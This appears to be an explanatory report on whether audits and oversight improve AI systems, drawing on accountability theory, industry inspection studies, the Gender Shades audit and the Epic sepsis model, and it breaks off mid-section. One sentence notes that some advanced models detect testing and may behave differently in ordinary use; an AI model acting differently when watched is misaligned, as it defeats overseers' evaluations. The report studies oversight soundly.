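# Whether accountability and oversight make AI systems more trustworthy and reliable

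## What would it mean for oversight to make an AI system more trustworthy?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which someone other than the system watches, reviews or can correct what the system does. Companies examine their own products, outside auditors test them, doctors and clerks check individual outputs before acting on them, people appeal automated decisions, and governments write and enforce rules. These checks apply both to simple software that sorts job applications and to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Accountability is narrower. It requires an actor to explain its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences.

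Supporters of these checks say they make AI systems better, while critics say they only hold the systems back. Both are claims about cause and effect, and nobody can test either without first defining "better".

### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which people use it. A system is trustworthy, meaning it deserves trust, if it is reliable and the people behind it are honest about its limits and answer for its failures. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system, which may be more or less than it deserves.

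Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust software or only rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as reliance plus some extra factor, which generally concerns the trusted party's willingness to do what they are relied on to do. A company that sells software can have this willingness, but the software itself doesn't. So it is simplest to take "a trustworthy AI system" to mean the system together with the organisation that is accountable for it.

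A hypothetical hiring tool shows how reliability, trustworthiness and trust differ. The tool scores job applications, and an employer interviews the people with high scores. Suppose an update makes the tool miss fewer qualified applicants, but the vendor tells nobody, still hides its error rates and still ignores complaints. The tool is more reliable, but people trust it no more than before. Trustworthiness includes reliability, so this case doesn't separate the two perfectly, but a vendor that conceals its errors and answers to nobody doesn't come to deserve trust through one good update. If the vendor instead publishes its error rates, warns employers not to use the tool for jobs on which it was never tested, and opens an office that investigates complaints, the tool becomes more trustworthy, even though its scores stay the same and few customers notice. An advertising campaign that doubled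 sales would increase trust without making the tool more reliable or trustworthy.

Somebody also has to decide what the tool is meant to do. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares AI systems with a power plant that produces electricity consistently but pollutes. Similarly, an AI system can pass ordinary engineering tests and still fail the ethical standards its maker has declared. If the hiring tool's job is to reproduce last year's shortlists, and last year's recruiters overlooked people returning from parental leave, the tool can be both reliable and unfair.

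In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Polls in 2007 found that 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but such figures measure attitudes, which may not match the evidence. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted the measles vaccine and exposed their children to the disease. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill therefore argues for trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused" rather than simply more trust.

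O'Neill draws two practical questions from this for any system of accountability. Does it get people to perform in a more trustworthy way, through incentives or other means? And does it help others decide whom to trust? A system can fail on either count. School league tables, one of her examples, are easy to read but rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that a good mark in one subject equals a good mark in another, and testing regimes can distort the education they are supposed to measure. She also notes that public trust fell during two or three decades of stricter accountability, and suspects that accountability was the wrong remedy. That inference is weaker than the rest of her argument, because trust should have fallen if the checks exposed real malpractice, which she grants they did in some cases.

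### Trustworthy or merely acceptable

The European Union's AI Act put the word "trustworthy" into law. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned AI practices with "unacceptable" risks and required that the remaining risks in high-risk systems be "acceptable", with a conformity assessment before a system went on sale. They object partly because acceptability is a value judgement, and the proposal left most of these judgements to developers, who want to sell the product. People affected by a system had no defined role.

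The other part is that a conformity assessment decides on a single date whether a system passes, whereas Laux and colleagues see trustworthiness as something an institution maintains through repeated checks, communication and accountability. The hiring tool might pass in January and go wrong in June, when the employer starts using it for a different kind of job.

Laux and colleagues also worry that official labels will create unearned trust. In a Japanese experiment they review, more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan for nursing patients over one made without AI when they were told that a human remained in the decision loop. A developer could give that assurance even if the human had no real influence on the outcome. The evidence on what builds trust is thin, though. Laux and colleagues started with 541 papers on AI and trust in the public sector and ended with nine empirical studies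 that fitted their question, none with participants from the EU.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which the CE mark, the European badge of conformity, is a useful proxy for people who cannot inspect a system themselves, and regulators oversee the certification behind it. Laux and colleagues also want intermediaries to check systems on the public's behalf, but they question whether those intermediaries will be impartial when the developer chooses and pays the assessor. The mark is therefore only about as reliable as the checks behind it. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that Article 1 of the final Act still promotes "trustworthy" AI, although the Act sets no explicit goal concerning human trust.

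### Who checks, what they see and what they can force

The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* by Mark Bovens (2007), who studied public administration rather than AI. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which need not be formal punishment. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish but can still be very effective in getting wrongs put right. He also counts bad publicity as a consequence.

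This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the hiring tool's vendor posts technical documents on its website, it is being transparent, but it is accountable only when a specific body can question it about them. A recruiter who overrides a score exercises oversight, but this doesn't make the vendor accountable, because the vendor hasn't explained anything to anyone.

An audit is a structured examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria. In an internal audit, the developer's own employees do the examining. Raji and colleagues argue for doing internal audits before launch, because insiders can look at training data and intermediate versions of a model that companies often guard as trade secrets, and because their findings can still prevent the product's release. The weakness of internal audits is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing.

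In an external audit, people outside the developer examine a system, usually to provide assurance, which means giving others justified confidence that a claim about the system is true. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing hiring tools under a New York City law, distinguishes direct assessment, where the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, where the developer runs the tests and the auditor reviews the evidence. Indirect verification is cheaper at scale but gives less protection against rubber-stamping. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who see more than most external auditors, since they work within an AI company with continuing access to its staff, data and models.

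Human oversight, in the narrow sense, means that a person reviews individual outputs and can accept or override them. Its best-known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have someone reconsider it. Regulation differs from all of these because a public authority can compel a company to act, within the limits set by law.

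| Check | Who checks | What they see | What they can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer's own staff | Potentially everything: data, code, design records | Nothing, unless managers agree |
| External audit | Outsiders, paid or unpaid | Anything from public outputs to full access | Usually nothing directly; clients, regulators or the press may act on the report |
| Human oversight | A person handling the case | One output at a time, and the file behind it | A different outcome in that case |
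| Contestability | The affected person, then a reviewer or court | One decision and whatever explanation comes with it | A fresh decision, and sometimes a wider ruling |
| Regulation | A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Repairs, fines or withdrawal, where the law allows |

Most of the people who can best see how a system works can't change it against the company's wishes. Human reviewers and people who appeal decisions have some power, but only over one case, so the tool stays the same for the next applicant.

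### Three possible results

Suppose an auditor gives the hiring tool 400 applications from qualified people, half of whom have had a career break. The tool wrongly rejects 16 of the 200 without a break (8%) and 48 of the 200 with one (24%), which is 16% overall.

The system may improve. The vendor finds that its training data contained few successful people with career breaks, so it retrains the tool. On new applications, the miss rate for that group drops from 24% to 9%.

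Or people may learn more about the system while the system itself stays the same. The vendor does nothing, but employers now know from the report where the tool is weak. A careful employer can have a recruiter read the applications it handles badly, which makes hiring fairer even though the tool still misses 24%. This is a real benefit, and it helps answer O'Neill's question about placing trust, but it depends on readers who understand the report and act on it.

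Finally, someone can restrict the system's use. If a regulator forbids employers to run the tool on applicants with career breaks, its overall miss rate falls from 16% to 8% because it no longer handles the hard cases. Someone who saw only the overall rate would think the tool had become twice as good, even though its code hasn't changed. Whether the excluded applicants are better off depends on how well recruiters now judge their files. The restriction helps if the recruiters miss 10% of the qualified people, but does harm if they miss 30%.

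One of the three can also lead to another. A vendor that has lost part of its market has a motive to repair the tool and win back customers. But the repair is a separate event and needs its own evidence.

### From finding to retest

An audit improves a system only if an auditor finds a fault, the finding reaches people who can act on it, those people have a reason to act, developers repair the system, and someone tests it again. As a made-up example, if each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so audits that look sensible could often change nothing.

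The search for faults can fail because the auditor lacks access or uses criteria that are too narrow. An auditor asked to examine sex and race, for example, may never look at career breaks. Even when an audit finds faults, the company may not fix them. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and companies have little incentive to change without public pressure or enforcement. Bovens writes that government audit offices likewise expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so they need a parliament to put pressure on the minister. Without such a body, a company can shelve the report or even advertise that an audit took place. Critics call it "audit washing" when a weak or irrelevant audit is used to make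 a system look sounder than it is.

A fault can also go unrepaired when responsibility for it is divided among several parties, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One firm supplied the hiring tool's data, another trained the model, and the employer chose the cut-off score, so each can blame the others. Raji and colleagues therefore advise internal auditors to identify early the decision makers who can bring about a response.

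Even a sincere repair may not work. The vendor might add a safeguard that raises the score of any application containing the words "career break" but does nothing for people who describe the gap differently. Or the safeguard might help one group and cause more people from another to be rejected. Only a retest that covers both groups would reveal this.

### What evidence would show an effect

A single good score after an audit is weak evidence that the audit improved the system. To show that it did, a researcher needs to measure the same thing before and after the audit, compare the change with that in similar systems that nobody audited, and use a test that the developer has not seen.

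Say the hiring tool's miss rate for people with career breaks falls from 24% to 12% in the year after the audit. Over the same year, comparable tools that no one audited go from 24% to 17%, perhaps because all the vendors adopted a better language model. Seven of the twelve points would probably have come anyway:

(24 − 12) − (24 − 17) = 5 percentage points.

The estimate of five points could be too high or too low. Vendors who volunteer for audits may already have been planning repairs, which would make the audit look more effective than it was. But Bovens notes that public scrutiny of one organisation teaches others what people expect of them, so the audit may have led unaudited vendors to improve too, and the comparison would then understate its effect. He also notes that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust beforehand. If a vendor fixes its tool the month before the auditors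 arrive because of the coming audit, a baseline measured on the day they arrive would miss that improvement, so the baseline has to be measured before the audit is announced.

The unseen test matters because a developer who has the auditor's 400 applications can tune the tool to them. Fresh applications of the same kind guard against that, but they are not always enough for advanced models. Some of these models show evaluation awareness, meaning they detect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently in ordinary use.

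Few studies of any kind of oversight meet this standard. One of the closer attempts is the follow-up to the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products, which compared companies named in the first audit with companies that were not. In 2007, Bovens found hardly any systematic comparative research on the effects of accountability. O'Neill thinks such research would be far more useful than surveys of public trust but also far harder to do, because measurements taken at a single point in time cannot show how much a form of accountability contributes to performance. A before-and-after measurement without a comparison group is weaker evidence, but it can still show that a system changed, though not why. A survey showing that people feel reassured is evidence only about trust.

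## Why might outside checks work, and what have other industries found?

Outsiders have been checking factories, workplaces, restaurants and company accounts for much longer than they have been checking AI. In a few of these fields, researchers have compared businesses that were checked with similar businesses that weren't, and sometimes a lottery decided which ones were checked. The results show whether outside checks have worked in other industries and under what conditions, though they can't settle whether checks work for AI.

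### Four ways a check could bring improvement

An outsider may find a fault that insiders missed. Developers tend to look for problems that bother them or their customers, but a fault may hurt other people. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers naturally listen to the police who use it rather than to the residents it affects. Official testers can miss faults too. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition products without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. It measured this after an outside audit raised the issue, and found that the products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

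Outside checks can also make it expensive to ignore faults. A company may know about a fault but leave it unrepaired to save money, until an outsider threatens to expose it. Shares in the drug company SuperGen plummeted after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that it had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was.

A company that expects auditors to find a fault may repair it before they arrive. American law gives accounting firms a similar incentive. A public board inspects their audits and doesn't publish the defects that a firm fixes within 12 months.

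Finally, a check can help good products sell. Suppose a sound hiring tool is worth $100,000 to an employer and a bad one $40,000, and half the tools on sale are sound. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay about $70,000. If a sound tool costs $80,000 to build, its vendor loses money on every sale and eventually stops selling it. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. A believable audit for $5,000 would let the vendor charge close to $100,000 and stay in business.

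Reputation can have some of the same effect as an auditor. In Los Angeles, before the county required restaurants to display hygiene grades, chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones, apparently because they had a reputation to protect, according to an article in Choices magazine. Franchised branches tended to be less clean than company-owned ones.

### When a repair pays

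A simple model shows when the threat of exposure is enough to bring about a repair. Let p be the chance that someone audits the system, d the chance that the auditor detects the fault, L the developer's loss if the fault comes out, and c the cost of repairing it. A developer who cares only about money repairs the fault if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose the chance of an audit is p = 0.5, the chance that an audit detects the fault is d = 0.3, the loss from exposure is L = $20 million and the repair costs c = $2 million. Leaving the fault in costs the developer 0.5 × 0.3 × $20 million = $3 million on average, so the developer pays for the repair. If the developer can hire a more compliant auditor, who would detect the fault only one time in ten, the expected loss drops to $1 million. The developer then does better by leaving the fault in, even though audits are as frequent and exposure is as costly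 as before. With these numbers, repair saves the developer money only if d is above 0.2.

Rare audits have the same effect as lenient ones. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces but has the resources to visit less than 1% of them. If p were 0.01 and d were still 0.3, a $2 million repair would pay for itself only if the loss exceeded $667 million.

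The model assumes that the developer already knows about the fault, so it doesn't cover audits that discover new ones. It leaves out other reasons for repair, such as customer complaints or the developer's own standards, and assumes that every repair works. It also treats p, d and L as separate quantities that the developer knows. In practice the developer is guessing, and a larger L gives the developer more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

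The most serious omission is that a developer can tune the system to the auditor's usual test instead of repairing the fault or ignoring it. Suppose this tuning costs $0.5 million and lowers d from 0.3 to 0.1. The developer's expected cost is then $0.5 million + $1 million = $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of a real repair ($2 million) or of doing nothing ($3 million). So a penalty large enough to make repair cheaper than neglect can still lead a developer to pass the test without fixing the fault.

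### Reasons to expect little from audits

Economists call this kind of tuning Goodhart's law. Once people have a stake in a measure, they work on the measure instead of the goal behind it. In one study that Raji and colleagues review, patients in 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. Patients who were there at the time benefited, but an inspector would overestimate how clean the hospital usually was.

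Another worry is capture, where auditors come to serve the client who pays them. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested pick lenient stations, and many don't return to a station that failed them. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits also found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Making auditors rotate between clients should reduce this leniency, but the evidence is mixed, partly because an auditor who stays longer learns more about the business.

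Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the broadest criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors of a complex organisation often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect its system of controls, checking whether it has a policy, a responsible manager and a record of that manager's checks. Organisations respond by becoming easier to audit, but not necessarily better at what they do. Some leave audits to a separate department while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff spend their time documenting work rather than doing it. Power called much of this ritual, because it gives people comfort without showing that anything has improved. When an audited organisation fails, people usually call for more auditing.

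Power describes a familiar way for audits to go wrong, but he didn't measure how often it happens. His criticism applies best to audits of paperwork, such as checking whether a factory has a pollution policy. It applies less to audits that measure what comes out of the factory's chimney, provided the auditor actually takes the measurements.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Outside audits often didn't work in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in waste water and smoke. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but the measurements alone should have brought the cost to roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind, so auditors were presumably making up some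 of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the audit in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
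- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these "backchecks". The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system, so the experiment compares two kinds of audit and can't show what would happen with no audit.

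Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have, however, so some false reporting remained.

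Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution (0.30 standard deviations), and air pollution showed no clear change. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. However, Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

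But the share of readings within the legal limits barely moved (from 57% to 60%, which could easily be chance) because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. When its own inspectors caught a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. In the model's terms, the reform raised d for every plant, but L was large only for the worst polluters, so they were the ones that cut their pollution.

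This experiment is about as strong as the evidence on audits gets, because it had a random comparison group and measured pollution separately from the audits. But the researchers changed four things at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

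### Workplace inspections in the United States

The Gujarat plants all had auditors, so research on American workplace inspections comes closer to comparing a check with no check. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, compared 409 California businesses in high-injury industries, randomly chosen for inspection, with 409 similar businesses that were not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or survival, which counts against the view that checks only hold businesses back.

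Officials drew the 409 names at random, but the researchers couldn't see the list they drew from and had to find matching businesses themselves, so the comparison wasn't fully random. For this reason the US Department of Labor, which reviewed the study, rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". Injuries followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more believable.

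The same researchers later studied a federal OSHA programme that used a real lottery to pick workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a sample of 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three (p = 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Only about 80% of the workplaces picked got an inspection, and counting only those, the reduction was 4%.

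In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The two estimates cover different periods. The 4% estimate is also conservative because it does not correct for inspectors later visiting 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery.

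In both versions the effect is real but modest at best. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most.

These were government inspections, with legal powers behind them, so they are weaker evidence for private auditors.

### Restaurant grades

Hygiene grades rely on customers instead of fines. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and about 20% fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and supporters often cited the 20% figure.

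While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader came to doubt the finding that grade cards had reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019). The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Hospital records from 1983 to 2009 showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California a few years before the cards appeared, and that illness was already falling from that peak. When they applied the original method to the neighbouring counties, which had not introduced grades, they found the same "effect".

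In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from the one in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that the grades also reduced illness in neighbouring counties. The benefit would have had to reach ten counties at once in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 or so restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak offers a simpler explanation. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and the state responded with stricter rules for egg producers. They add that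 if the grades did affect neighbouring counties, the original comparison was unsound.

The reanalysis is more convincing, and the 20% figure shouldn't count as evidence that grades prevent illness. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings that scores rose and customers responded to the grades, so those still stand. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. LAist reported that seventeen years after the cards were introduced, county health officials admitted that restaurants with significant violations were still getting an A.

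### When being accountable improves judgment

Checks also affect how people make decisions when they expect to answer for them. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this effect in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability sometimes improves judgment, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse.

People tend to think harder and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, not only how it turned out.

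Many people who know what their audience wants to hear shift their position towards it. Those who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. Extra effort also doesn't supply missing knowledge, so someone who has never learned to allow for small samples won't start doing so because a reviewer will check their work. Being accountable can even make people do worse when they have irrelevant information, because they try to use all of it.

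Most of these experiments studied individuals making judgments in a laboratory, so applying them to companies takes some guesswork. Still, they suggest that timing matters. If a vendor knows before building a hiring tool that an auditor will ask about career breaks, it has a reason to check how the tool treats them, but once it has advertised the tool as fair, it has a reason to argue with the auditor. Psychologists have since tested whether accountability reduces automation bias.

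### What carries over to AI

Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit and inspection schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes, to find lessons for AI policy. They conclude that requiring an audit achieves little by itself. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no different from a self-audit. They recommend accreditation, a national system for reporting AI incidents, a register of audit results, and a body to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

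The case for independence applies well to AI because it depends on incentives, not technology. An AI evaluator who needs the developer's next contract is in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. The evidence for the other recommendations is more uneven, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Most studies examine one feature at a time, but one feature may depend on another. For example, access to a company's records may be useful only to an independent auditor.

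The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle for AI audits. Gujarat had a known limit for suspended particles, and the engineering colleges could repeat a measurement at the same place with the same method. But two competent auditors of a hiring tool might disagree about which applicants to compare and how many errors are too many. In 2022 Raji and colleagues found no clear expectations about what a good AI audit involves or who is qualified to do one.

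Other industries have had this problem too. In one study, food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Narrower questions would also help. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, rather than whether it is biased. But very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking, which is what Power complained about.

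AI systems also change faster than factories. The typical backcheck in Gujarat took place 10 days after the audit, when the plant still had the same boiler. An AI vendor could have replaced its model by then, so the audit would describe a system no longer in use. This adds to Laux and colleagues' case for repeated checks over a single one. Repeated audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said it would stop.

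In some ways AI should be easier to check. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model an auditor tested, so someone else can repeat the test months later, which is impossible with smoke from a factory. A single repair can reach every user. And only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could examine all of them, whereas OSHA has to choose among millions of workplaces. But far more employers use hiring tools, and their chance of being audited could be as low as it is for the workplaces OSHA oversees.

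A regulator like Gujarat's may be what AI lacks most. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had utilities cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants. Even there, honest audits changed behaviour only at plants that risked serious penalties. If nobody can impose a comparable loss on an AI developer, the public may learn more about its system from an equally honest audit, but the system may stay the same.

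## Did AI products improve after public audits?

Most public audits of AI products have no legal force. Academics or journalists test a product from outside, publish the results and name the company, which can then repair the product or do nothing. The company mainly risks losing its reputation and some customers. Researchers have rarely retested the same product, so the evidence is limited to a few cases, and in the best-known one the products clearly got better.

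### Gender Shades

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Megvii's product is called Face++. Developers could pay to build these products into their own apps, and the auditors had the same access as those developers.

The face collections that researchers normally used for such tests were as much as 77% male and 95% lighter-skinned, so some faults were very hard to detect. If darker-skinned women make up 2% of the photographs and a product gets 35% of those wrong, these mistakes add only 0.7 percentage points to its overall error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries. It was 45% female and 46%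 darker-skinned, and a dermatologist classified the skin types. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but they got between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women wrong.

The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, first in a New York Times article and then at an academic conference on 24 February. IBM released a new version of its product the day before the conference. Naming three rivals together put extra pressure on each, since a company that did nothing would look worse once the others had improved.

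*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added products from two companies the first audit had left out, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong, excluding photographs in which it found no face.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
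|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 190 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% | – |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% | – |

All three audited products improved a lot without getting worse for any group. But every product still made the most errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM's got one in six of them wrong.

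IBM had rebuilt the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Neither figure is false, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have underestimated how often the product fails.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The Gender Shades audit probably caused some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, which comes close to acknowledging its influence. If face software had simply been getting better everywhere, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not cover, should have improved too. Yet in August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as those of the audited companies fifteen months earlier.

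We can't tell from the published numbers how large the audit's effect was, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women when it was later tested. If its error rate was 50% in 2017, it improved by 19 points without being publicly named, which is as much as Microsoft improved. If the rate was already 31%, Amazon's product didn't improve at all, and the audit would deserve most of the credit for Microsoft's progress.

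The two companies were also not a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit. Since Kairos also knew about the problem, the comparison is between companies that the auditors named and companies that they didn't. Kairos's 22.5% suggests that knowing about a fault motivates a company less than being publicly named for it, but this is evidence from only one company.

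IBM's quick release could have been a response to the audit, but some of the work may have been under way before the notice arrived. Sixty-six days is not long to gather new photographs, retrain a model and release it.

The products may have got better at the test without getting better at the task. The auditors had not given the photographs to any company, which is a strength of the study. But their paper described the benchmark well enough for IBM to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its product to portraits of politicians. Raji and Buolamwini recognised this and wanted someone to repeat the test on a different balanced set of faces.

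Even a real improvement at guessing gender may not carry over to other uses of face software. The police, for example, are more interested in whether two photographs show the same person, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found large racial gaps on that task. It tested 189 algorithms in 2019, after the three companies had updated their products, and African American women often had the highest rates of false matches. The test is too old to be a good guide to the products now on sale, but it shows that the 2018 updates had not solved the wider problem.

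Repairing the products also harmed people who had nothing to do with the audit. To get more varied training data, IBM compiled a collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured. An auditor who measures only error rates would see the improvement but miss this harm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Gender Shades was followed by a retest, but no one had measured the comparison companies earlier. By contrast, researchers have tested the old and new versions of a hospital product made by Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, on the same patients. These tests leave little doubt that the product improved, but it is much less clear that outside criticism was the reason.

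Epic's model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals use the model, which recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score gets high. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

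Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

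Michigan's result was similar to those from other sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average score of 0.65 for the same version, which scored 0.54 at one hospital.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. Singh did not dispute Epic's calculations, but objected that hospitals want alerts about patients their doctors have missed.

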